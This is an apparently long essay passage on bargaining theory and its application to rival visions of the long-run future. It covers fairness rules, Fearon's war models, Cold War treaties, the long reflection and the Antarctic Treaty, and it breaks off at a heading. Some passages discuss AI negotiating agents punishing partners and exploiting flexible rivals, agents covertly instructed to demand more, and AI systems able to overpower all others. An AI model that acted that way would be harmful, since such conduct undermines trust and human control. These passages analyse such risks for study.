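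In the cases that the political scientist Stephen Krasner studied in *Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier* (1991), the main difficulty was settling on one bargain. Governments agree that two radio stations shouldn't use the same frequency, but disagree about who should get which frequencies. Krasner concludes that such disputes are about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, and that the relative power of states explains much of the outcome. States created common rules where none could impose its choice, as with the radio spectrum, and those rules changed as power shifted. They created no common rules where power was very unequal and they disagreed on principles, as with broadcasting across borders.

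### Two fair rules with different results

Suppose the maximiser and the preservationist are dividing a region of space, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The maximiser's value is a, the share it receives. The preservationist is fully satisfied with half the region, so its value is 1 if it gets at least half and 2(1 − a) if it gets less. With the maximiser's value listed first, the best available outcomes run from (0, 1) through (0.5, 1) to (1, 0). Outcomes before (0.5, 1) aren't strictly on the Pareto frontier, because the maximiser could take more without hurting the preservationist.

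The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is a × 2(1 − a), which is largest when a is 0.5, so the Nash solution is (0.5, 1). Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed instead that each side should get the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is 1 for both sides, so their values must be equal. Solving a = 2(1 − a) gives a = 2/3, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (0.67, 0.67).

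Both rules treat the parties alike and waste nothing, but the preservationist does better under the first and the maximiser under the second. If each insists on the rule that favours it, the preservationist demands 1 and the maximiser demands 0.67. No division can satisfy both demands, so neither party gets anything.

Both sides can argue in good faith, because each rule has a real flaw. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, options that nobody expects to choose can change the result. If the preservationist could make it impossible, before the talks began, for the maximiser to hold more than two thirds of the region, the maximiser's best possible outcome would fall to 0.67. The solution would then move to (0.57, 0.86), even though the old solution would still be available, so the preservationist would gain from this restriction. The Nash solution would stay at (0.5, 1).

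The Nash rule can make one side worse off when there is more to share. Suppose that in another negotiation the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and on to (1, 0). The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). A new technology then makes (1, 0.7) possible, along with everything on the line between it and (0, 1). The Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so the second party falls from 0.75 to 0.7 even though the change only added options. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would instead give each party about 0.77. Under the Nash rule, a party in this position would have reason to obstruct the abundance that Drexler expects to bring rivals together.

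Power affects both rules through the disagreement point. In the original example, if the maximiser could get 0.4 without a deal while the preservationist still got nothing, the Nash solution would move from (0.5, 1) to (0.7, 0.6).

### When AI systems negotiate by different rules

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, expect this problem to arise between AI systems that different companies train separately and then use as negotiators. In one of their games, two players each choose a composer. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. A rule that maximises the total favours Bach, while one that protects the worse-off player favours Stravinsky. The Nash rule maximises the product of the two players' average payoffs,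 so it favours tossing a coin, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5.

Requiring impartiality can at least exclude unreasonable demands. If the choice were between (15, 10) and (1, 11), no rule that treated the players alike would choose the second, even though both outcomes are on the Pareto frontier.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two methods designed to produce cooperation. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same fairness rule, and much worse if they followed different ones. In one game, some agents thought a partner was cheating when it was following a different fairness rule, and punished it.

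The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable rules instead of a single one. When an agent noticed that its partner was following a different rule, it picked again from its own set. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. But the flexible agents were easy to exploit. If an agent accepts either of two rules and its partner accepts only one of them, they always end up with the partner's rule. Each company therefore has a reason to make its agent stubborn, and if they all do, the original problem returns. These were also small games in which every agent knew exactly what the others wanted, whereas real negotiators have reasons to hide what they want.

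### Why rational parties fight

A fight usually destroys something, so both sides should prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, have equal chances of winning a war over it, and would each lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Each side can expect 0.4 from war, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 0.4. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why states sometimes fight even when such settlements are available, and finds two main answers.

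One reason two sides may fail to agree on a bargain is that each has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose state A doesn't know whether B is weak, with a 40% chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 70% chance. If war would cost each side 0.1 of the value of what they are disputing, a weak B would accept a 0.3 share and a strong B would demand 0.6. If A offers 0.6, B accepts either way and A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.3, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.7, but a strong B fights and A can expect only 0.2. The low offer is better for A on average if A thinks B is more than 40% likely to be weak. A then knowingly risks a war that both would have preferred to avoid. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would make the same announcement.

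Fearon's other answer is that a side may be unable to commit itself to a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both answers to a race for superintelligence and describes the second problem as more dangerous. For example, one of two equal powers might be about to complete a system that would let it win any later war. It promises its rival half of everything. If the rival expects to get only a tenth once the system works, it would rather fight now, when fighting is worth four-tenths to it. Both would prefer the even split, but the first power can't guarantee that it will keep its promise.

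A third possible cause of war, which Fearon finds less convincing, is that the stakes can't be divided. *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, mentions shared control and side-payments as ways around this. Two states that claim one holy city could govern it together, or one could compensate the other for giving it up. Space is easy to divide in principle, but the power to enforce the division may not be. In a later paper, Fearon points out that a faction that takes control of a state after a civil war can eliminate its opponents, so promises to share power are hard to believe and power becomes effectively indivisible. An AI system that could overpower all others would also make power effectively indivisible, even if there were plenty of galaxies to share.

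### A long future makes parties hold out

Fear of retaliation helps people who meet repeatedly to keep their agreements. Tingley mentions the argument that trench units in the First World War became more cooperative because they faced one another for so long. On this view, the more the parties care about the future, the more likely they are to cooperate.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows that states must agree on a deal as well as enforce it. In his model, two states first argue over two deals, each preferring a different one, and the first to give way accepts the deal it likes less. They then enter a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either can cheat. Quick detection of cheating and terms that treat similarly powerful states alike make both deals easier to enforce. Caring more about the future also helps enforcement, but it makes each state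 value its preferred deal more and mind delay less, so both hold out longer.

If the two states don't settle at once, the average delay in the model is (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]), where x and y are the yearly values of the better and worse deals to one state, c₁ and c₂ are each state's yearly cost of having no deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. With x = 1, y = 0, both costs at 5 and a discount rate of 10% a year, the average delay is one year. At 1% it is ten years, and at 0.1% it is a century. Many people who want to shape the long-run future think it is wrong to discount later lives at all, and at a rate of zero the formula gives an endless delay.

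Fearon doesn't claim that every long-lasting issue produces a stalemate. Standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement when there are many possible deals and both sides have full information. When each side is unsure what the other would accept, some models predict long delays and others don't. His evidence is also suggestive rather than systematic. Negotiators in trade rounds repeatedly let deadlines pass while waiting for each other to concede, whereas central banks that want to steady a currency for a few weeks tend to agree quickly.

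A shared danger should shorten the argument, because each month without a deal carries some risk. Fearon's model can be adapted to estimate how much this helps. Suppose the parties don't discount the future, each values its preferred deal at 0.8 and the other deal at 0.6, and every month of argument carries a 1% risk of a catastrophe worth 0. A party that holds out for another month has a 1% chance of losing the 0.6 it could have had by giving way, and gains an extra 0.2 if its rival gives way. Holding out is worthwhile if the rival has more than a 3% chance of giving way that month. In the equilibrium where both sides hold out, each gives way at that 3% rate, so in any month a settlement is six times as likely as a catastrophe, and the chance that the catastrophe comes first is one in seven.

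If the monthly risk doubles, each party gives way twice as fast, so the chance of catastrophe stays at one in seven. The chance is lower if the parties disagree less about the deals. With deals worth 0.72 and 0.68, it falls to about 3%.

By Fearon's reasoning, a deal over the whole long-run future is hard both to reach and to enforce. The parties have a strong reason to hold out for better terms, since they may never get to renegotiate, and retaliation can't enforce a deal if one party can win permanently by cheating once. A party may also hold out because it expects to grow stronger. Tomasik, who thinks that the movement to reduce wild animals' suffering could become much larger, wouldn't want it to settle early for too little. He compares the movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Holding out can backfire, as it did for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010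 and was worth less than that by 2012.

Tomasik also considers how parties could keep a bargain after spreading through space. If delegates from across our supercluster of galaxies met at its centre, the round trip would take about 110 million years at the speed of light. The inhabitants of distant galaxies might also destroy any inspectors sent to them. He therefore suggests dividing everything up before anyone leaves, or sending a mixture of all the factions to every galaxy to keep one another in check. Even then, minds that changed over billions of years might stop wanting what their founders had agreed to.

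### Bargaining by threat

Threats can also improve a party's terms, as they did for the robber who wanted a wallet. In the division of space between the maximiser and the preservationist, if the maximiser can commit to an act that would make failure to agree worth −1 to the preservationist instead of 0, the Nash solution moves from (0.5, 1) to (0.75, 0.5). The maximiser's payoff rises by half even though it has created nothing.

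In the Forethought essay that proposed giving one side the Milky Way, Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish such threats from trade by how the victim sees the result. After a trade, both sides are glad to have met. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples.

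Successful threats transfer resources, but threats that someone carries out can do far more damage. Suppose that 1% of all resources goes into carrying out threats and the other 99% produces good things. Someone who weights goods and bads equally would value the result at 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, close to the best possible value of 1. Weighting bads 50 times as heavily would reduce that to 0.49, and weighting them 100 times as heavily would make the future slightly worse than nothing. The strictest suffering-focused stakeholder would give no credit for the good 99% and see only a loss.

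This can also happen without heavy weights, on views that limit how much good things can add to the value of the world but not how much bad things can subtract. On such a view, a richer civilisation soon reaches the limit on goods, while the harm from threats keeps growing with its resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore conclude that preventing destructive threats is worth doing even if it takes a great deal of effort and resources. They aren't sure that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, because the parties best placed to make them would lose out. They also admit that they haven't studied the subject closely. Little research on it is public, partly because describing threats in detail can make them more likely.

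### Making failure less harmful

If the parties can't agree which deal is fair, they may still be able to agree on a way to make conflict less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, 2022) considers parties who act through representatives, which could be AI systems. By default, each party tells its representative to do as well as it can. A safe Pareto improvement is a different set of instructions that leaves every party at least as well off as the default would have, however the representatives would have played. The parties can therefore agree to it without estimating how likely a conflict is or deciding who deserves to win it.

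Suppose two AI agents negotiate for two companies, and each can demand or yield. If one demands and the other yields, their companies get 2 and 0. If both yield, each company gets 1. If both demand, a conflict follows and each company gets −5. The companies could replace the conflict with a penalty that leaves each with −1. But if the agents know that the outcome is now milder, they will demand more often. In the safe version, the companies therefore instruct the agents to choose as though they would still get −5 if both demanded.

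The table assumes that both agents play the equilibrium in which they demand equally often.

| What happens if both demand | Chance that each agent demands | Chance of a clash | Average value to each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (−5) | 1/6 | 3% | 0.83 |
| Penalty (−1), and agents choose accordingly | 1/2 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Penalty (−1), but agents choose as if it were −5 | 1/6 | 3% | 0.94 |

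Simply making the clash milder leaves both companies worse off. Under the safe version, however, the agents behave exactly as they would have by default, but a clash does less damage. Both companies are therefore better off if there is a clash and unaffected otherwise, even if the probabilities in the table are wrong.

The guarantee depends on both companies giving the instructions honestly. Suppose one company secretly told its agent that the penalty was mild, while its rival's agent continued to demand only a sixth of the time. The first company's agent could then demand every time and average 1.5, while the rival's would average −0.17. So each company needs to be able to inspect the other's agent, or at least its instructions. The agents must also treat the altered game as they would have treated the original, which is hard to verify in a system that learns.

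The companies might also disagree about which substitute to use. A penalty that gives one company 0 and the other −2 is also better for both than −5, so they have a new, less dangerous bargaining problem. The method also doesn't correct unfair outcomes, so an agent that would have yielded to a bully by default still yields.

Tobias Baumann had earlier suggested using a similar idea against threats. An agent that cares about suffering could be made to care just as strongly about preventing something harmless, such as the destruction of a worthless object. Someone who wanted to extort resources from the agent could then threaten the object, and nobody would suffer if they carried out the threat. This works only if the threatener believes that the agent really cares about the object, and finds threatening it at least as useful as threatening to cause suffering. Even then, the agent may still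 lose its resources.

### The United States and the Soviet Union

The Cold War tested whether parties with opposed visions of the future could choose a bargain and keep it. Soviet doctrine held that communism would replace capitalism everywhere, and many American leaders hoped to see communism disappear. Both sides feared a nuclear war. In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

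During the 1950s this fear led to almost no agreements on weapons. Soviet leaders rejected inspections on their territory because they expected the Americans to use them for spying. Nikita Khrushchev compared this to putting a mouse in a room with cheese and expecting the mouse to leave it alone. American officials replied that nobody could enforce a treaty without inspections. Fearon suspects that the greater obstacle was a contest over terms. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military production indefinitely, and that the United States shouldn't give up its bargaining power for little in return. He expected to get a better deal by waiting.

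The first major agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union covered things that each side could check from outside. The two governments had argued for six years about a ban on all nuclear tests, mainly over inspections. In 1963 they banned only the tests they could detect without inspections. Satellites later let each side count the other's missile launchers, which made the 1972 treaties possible.

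| Agreement | What the parties agreed | How they checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Each side's own instruments | Still in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Strict limits on missile defences | Mainly satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | A freeze on long-range missile launchers | Mainly satellites | Its five-year term ended in 1977 |
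| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | No inspection system | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections on site | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | At most 6,000 long-range warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules | Inspections on site and exchanges of data | Expired in 2009 |
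| New START, 2010 (with Russia) | At most 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Inspections on site and exchanges of data | Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the term ended in 2026 |

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty in the same year as the missile treaties, but gave themselves no good way to check compliance with it. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. A shared horror of germ warfare evidently wasn't enough to make it keep its promise.

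The agreements of 1963 and 1972 are the best evidence that rivals with opposed ideals can cooperate, but they didn't require much of either side. The test ban left both free to test underground. SALT I froze the number of launchers but didn't limit the warheads on each missile, so both sides added warheads. Fearon cites the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argue that such agreements did not dramatically change either country's weapons policy. Deep cuts and on-site inspections came only from 1987 onwards, when Gorbachev was reforming the Soviet system and its ideal was moving closer to the American one. Those later treaties are therefore weaker evidence of what parties can achieve while their visions remain opposed.

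Several of the treaties collapsed after the contest between communism and capitalism ended. The United States left the missile defence treaty because it wanted protection against other countries, such as North Korea. It left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and American officials complained that the treaty didn't bind China. Russia suspended New START a year after invading Ukraine. The treaties had been a modus vivendi, and they became vulnerable when new rivals, new weapons or a new war changed what each government thought it needed.

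Under the INF Treaty, the side that suspected cheating could at least respond in kind. The United States tested a missile that the treaty had banned within weeks of leaving it. But a state that caught its rival secretly building a decisive AI system might not have time to build its own.

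## Whether the choice of an ideal can be postponed

If a treaty stopped rivals from racing to build a decisive AI system, they would still have to decide what the future should be like. The fifth premise is that they can postpone this decision, and that nothing they do in the meantime will settle it. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a deliberate delay, which they call the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), quote MacAskill's view that "many centuries" of this would be worthwhile before people did anything irreversible, such as spreading across the stars or locking in values so that nobody could change them later.

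Viatopia is a broader idea than the long reflection. It is an intermediate state from which society can reach a very good future. MacAskill describes it in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as a way station, and treats the long reflection as one form it could take. People can often recognise a good way station before they know where they are going. A teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that a good education keeps options open, and travellers lost in the wilderness can sensibly climb to higher ground to look around.

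### A way station instead of a blueprint

MacAskill thinks utopian blueprints have a bad record, because every generation has confidently designed perfect societies that its descendants found appalling, and that today's designs will probably fare no better. Protopianism, as the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it, is close to Popper's advice to fix the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks protopianism gives too little guidance when transformative AI raises many huge problems at once. For example, governments might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. Gaus's objection that removing evils one by one can lead away from the best society also counts against protopianism.

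A defender of Popper could reply that people can compare the urgency of two problems without knowing where society is heading. That is true of disease and poverty, but the choice between speed and caution depends on how much the long-run future matters, and the rivals disagree about that.

MacAskill's provisional list of what an interim society would need starts from Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want. As the equivalents for a society, he suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. The society would also have to keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and run its debates so that better arguments win over time. It would need to be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it.

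The essay promised a more concrete account later. In an interview recorded a month afterwards with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill compared the task to the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left room for experiments. The interview's summary still lists how widely to spread power, who should have it, and when to make the major decisions as key questions. In August 2026, Goldstein and Salib also called the details an open research question.

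They point to a stricter definition in a footnote to MacAskill's essay, which counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They imagine a small group with good morals who could end democracy and steer society themselves. The coup has a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the maximum, and otherwise produces nothing of value. Keeping democracy is certain to produce a society worth 45%. The coup's expected value is only 10%, but it is the only way to reach a viatopia. This is a good reason not to take just any risk to reach the threshold, though MacAskill doesn't recommend such gambles in his essay.

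Groups with rival ideals have a further problem with the definition, because they measure value differently. Suppose four groups have incompatible ideals, each equally likely to prevail after the reflection, and each group values its own ideal at 1 and the others at 0. The interim society is then worth 0.25 to every group, so none of them would call it a viatopia. If reflection had a chance q of producing an ideal that all four valued at 1, the interim society would be worth q + (1 − q)/4 to each group, which reaches 0.5 only if q is at least a third.

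### Would waiting bring agreement?

People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that these goods are popular because they serve many different ends, so people's agreement on them doesn't show that they share most of their values. For example, a person who thinks that only pleasure matters and a person who thinks that only satisfied desires matter both want people to be healthy. But with much more powerful technology, the first might want to turn life into uniform bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy, which the second might consider worse than an ordinary life.

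People with different ideals can therefore have similar priorities for a long time. Both might begin with curing easily treatable diseases and ending extreme poverty, but eventually pursuing a near-best future by one ideal will rule out a near-best future by the other. The human preservationist and the successionist could work together against pandemics for decades and then split over whether to give power to artificial minds.

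People may also agree less than they appear to, because those with unusual moral views face disapproval and sometimes coercion. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could diverge much more as they reflect further. Similarly, two walkers who leave the same spot in any direction are still close together after 10 metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

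They also don't think that the existence of moral truth would guarantee agreement. Even if moral realists are right that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, the truth may strike most people as alien. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, many may avoid learning a truth that would require sacrifices. If they don't, people may learn the truth and ignore it, just as some people believe they should give to charity but never do.

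If there is no such truth, people have even less reason to converge. Each person's considered view will depend on their starting intuitions and on how far they are willing to let an argument move them from those intuitions. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences were best and which kinds of brain produced them most efficiently.

The case for optimism rests mainly on better information and advice. Many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disputes come from errors in reasoning that people would correct once somebody pointed them out. AI could help with both, and might also be much better at ethics than people are. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that the human brain may be so unsuited to philosophy that even the greatest philosophers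 can barely do it. Some readers of Moorhouse and MacAskill's drafts were so confident that moral views would converge that they thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that AI will probably correct many factual errors, but they doubt that people will follow its moral advice. Politicians, for example, choose advisers who share their outlook. Someone might also suspect that long reflection would persuade them to give the money for their partner's birthday present to strangers, and still buy the present. The moral progress of recent centuries is weak evidence that it will continue, because much of it came from groups that campaigned for themselves, which chickens can't do and digital minds designed never to complain couldn't do either.

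Goldstein and Salib reply that people who avoid moral truth to protect their beliefs lose chances to spread them. A visionary who retreats to the desert may die without followers, while an evangelist who preaches to everyone wins converts but might change his own mind in any of those conversations. If open debate favours true ideas over merely catchy ones, people who keep talking should gradually move towards the truth. Their conclusion depends heavily on that condition, and the success of false rumours on social media is some evidence against it.

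The comparison with walkers also assumes that nothing guides them toward the same place. If good arguments pull everyone in the same direction, longer reflection brings people closer together. No society has reflected for centuries with AI advisers, so convergence remains possible, but it is too uncertain for rivals to stake their ideals on it. If reflection left them far apart, they could still trade, but a compromise they would accept now may seem intolerable once their views have diverged. They should therefore agree, before they start to wait, on what happens if they never converge.

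### Can an interim order be neutral?

Some ideals would do better than others out of the waiting itself. Each of the four stakeholders could object to something on MacAskill's list.

| What the interim society would have | Who might object |
|---|---|
| Abundance and advanced technology | The human preservationist, if the technology changes people beyond recognition |
| Very low risk of catastrophe | The strictest suffering-focused stakeholder, if survival becomes more likely but the future is no kinder |
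| Many futures still possible | The happiness maximiser, if keeping them possible means leaving most of space empty |
| Arrangements that nobody can easily overturn | The successionist, if those arrangements keep humans in charge |

Waiting also benefits anyone who likes things roughly as they are. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that society should keep its options open forever and never settle on how to live. If that also meant staying on Earth under human government, the result would closely resemble the modest, stable human future that the preservationist ranks first. The preservationist would then have a reason to prolong the debate, and could demand better terms from anyone in a hurry to end it.

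Goldstein and Salib doubt that the world needs a special interim order. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to manage even the far future, including the settlement of space. They ask whether the standard arguments for each institution would still hold after transformative AI and enormous growth. Markets draw out knowledge that people can't put into words and reveal only by choosing between goods at different prices, so even a powerful AI planner might struggle to collect it. Voters don't need to know the best policy, only to notice that things are going badly and remove the government. The power to remove a government would matter more if dictators could live for centuries. They concede that another argument for democracy, that voting pools many people's information, would weaken if AI made everyone's forecasts accurate.

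They are also less worried than MacAskill that whoever reaches space first will keep it indefinitely. Standard Oil had an enormous early lead in oil but doesn't dominate world markets today. They expect trade, new inventions and, if necessary, laws against monopolies to spread control of space in the same way. That hope is reasonable for resources that people want to sell, but a settler who considers a galaxy sacred may refuse every offer.

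On their view, the long reflection could be much less liberal than it sounds. At 3% growth a year, the world economy would be more than 360 times its present size after two centuries. A society that wanted two hundred years to think before anything changed radically would have to stop even this modest growth, and might have to ban AI development and space settlement. If the reflection only means that people keep arguing while the economy grows, liberal societies have been doing that for centuries. An AI system could do millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour. But if its conclusions shocked people, society would have to either force them to obey or let the AI try to persuade them, which might fail.

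Liberal institutions aren't neutral between the four ideals either. Goldstein and Salib judge markets by how well people satisfy their preferences, and they admit that an efficient market could go badly wrong by other standards, such as how much pleasure there is. It might supply its customers perfectly while digital minds that owned nothing suffered. If those minds could vote, whoever could afford to run the most copies could in effect buy an election, because the makers of digital minds can shape their preferences. Besides limits on copying, Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AI systems that merely do their owners' bidding, or capping AI systems' combined share of the vote.

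Any such cap would affect whether humans or machines inherited the future, which is the question the preservationist and the successionist want to postpone. A rule against only irreversible steps would also favour the preservationist, because people can grant votes to a trillion artificial minds after a century of debate far more easily than they can take those votes away. The successionist might still accept this rule for a fixed period, in return for a guarantee that a later generation would reconsider.

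### Futures that nobody chose

Competition could also settle the future while everyone waits. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. It fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights over territory with hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although the early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers.

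Digital minds might change much faster. If they had to compete for work, those that worked hardest would make the most copies of themselves, and in one extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they would stop being conscious because consciousness didn't help them compete. In space, settlers who used all their resources to spread further could gradually outcompete those who didn't. By the time anyone wanted to choose an ideal, those choosing might have values that none of the original parties shared.

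Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that are useful in competition but bad in the long run. States could agree among themselves to restrain competition, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s. Without any outside authority, the fishers divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. Finally, defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals and live as it liked.

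If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three of these conditions fail, its probability is at least the chance that they all fail. Assadi uses this method but doesn't give a number. As an illustration, someone who thinks each condition has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). To bring this minimum below 1%, they would have to raise each chance to about 79%.

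A world government strong enough to stop competition might choose the future by itself. MacAskill told Wiblin that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrated power because it leaves fewer actors able to cause a catastrophe. He thinks a single ruler would probably have the wrong values, since past dictators such as Stalin and Hitler had terrifying personalities. He also expects a person without equals to reflect less because nobody pushes back. Rivals could avoid this danger by agreeing to restrain themselves, but they would have to solve all the problems of bargaining and enforcement while they wait. Least cooperation would be needed if communities could easily defend themselves, but this would not help victims inside a well-defended community.

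### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and many people alive now would die before a postponed future arrived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would raise that to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the alternative is never to build it, launching it immediately increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years.

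Bostrom also considers waiting for the technology to become safer. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, about 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as a year of safety work raises the chance of surviving the launch by a larger proportion than that. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and about eight months if it starts at 20%. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, these delays rise to 11.3 years and 2.6 years.

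A person who cares only about whether humanity has a long-run future can use the same rule with a different yearly loss. Suppose dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. That person should wait until the risk from AI is just under 1%, which takes about 38 years from a starting risk of 50%. The two calculations use the same facts about AI, so the gap between 9 years and 38 comes entirely from a disagreement about whose interests count. The parties would have to settle part of that disagreement before they could agree on how long to wait.

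Few people would accept everything that Bostrom's simplest model implies. Because it counts only expected years of life, it would favour a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people if the rest then lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and a version of the model that allows for this generally favours somewhat more caution. He also says that a full judgement would have to include future generations, and that even very long delays can be right from their point of view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests giving the argument a smaller role, as one caucus in a "moral parliament". In a negotiation between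 rival ideals, the old and the sick would be entitled to such a caucus whatever the other members thought of their reasoning.

Delaying superintelligence is different from delaying the choice of an ideal. If people could build AI that cured diseases safely, patients would lose nothing while others debated what to do with distant galaxies. Bostrom thinks the best plan is often to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A happiness maximiser would still lose something by postponing the choice of an ideal, because the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach every year. But the fraction lost each year is tiny, so the maximiser should accept a long wait for even a small improvement in the odds of a very good future. The case against waiting is much stronger for farmed animals.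 People slaughter more than 70 billion land animals in factory farms each year, and the suffering-focused stakeholder would have good reason to demand that this not continue through centuries of reflection.

### Setting claims aside in Antarctica

Rivals who refuse to give up their aims may still agree not to pursue them for a while. By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own. In 1959 these nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets the parties inspect one another's stations.

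Article IV made this possible by leaving the question of ownership unanswered. A country does not give up its claim by signing, and it does not have to recognise anyone else's. Nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

The rule about activities matters most, because it removes the reason to race to build bases. Suppose two countries each value a disputed territory at 100. A new base costs 5 and raises its builder's chance of eventually getting the territory by 10 percentage points, at the rival's expense. Building is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to either country, whatever the other does, but if both build, their chances stay the same and each has spent 5 for nothing. Under Article IV, a base does not strengthen a country's claim, so neither has a reason to build one for that purpose.

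The arrangement has lasted for more than sixty years and survived the 1982 war between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands. But governments haven't entirely stopped competing. In 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to one of its bases so that her child would be born there, which made sense only if the birth might one day support its territorial claim. The treaty also favoured its original members, because countries that joined later could vote only if they did substantial research in Antarctica, which is expensive. In 1983 Malaysia took the matter to the United Nations, arguing that the continent should belong to all humanity.

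The treaty has no end date, so the claims may stay suspended indefinitely. In 1991 the parties added a ban on mining, which any voting member can ask to review from 2048. If they disagree then, the ban normally continues until they have put binding rules for mining in place. This protects parties who want the ban, whereas an agreement that expires, as SALT I did, protects those who want to be free of its limits. Rivals who postpone a choice between ideals may therefore disagree as much about what happens if later talks fail as about the choice itself.

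Antarctica was also an unusually easy case. In 1959 nobody lived there permanently, there was little money to be made, and nobody died because the land was left alone. A claim is a legal position, so governments can freeze it by agreeing that nothing done in the meantime will affect it. They could do the same for claims to distant galaxies while nobody can reach them. But power over AI depends on chips, data and skilled engineers. A developer that kept acquiring these during a pause would be stronger afterwards, even if every party had agreed that nothing done during the pause would count.

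## What AI statements and agreements have achieved

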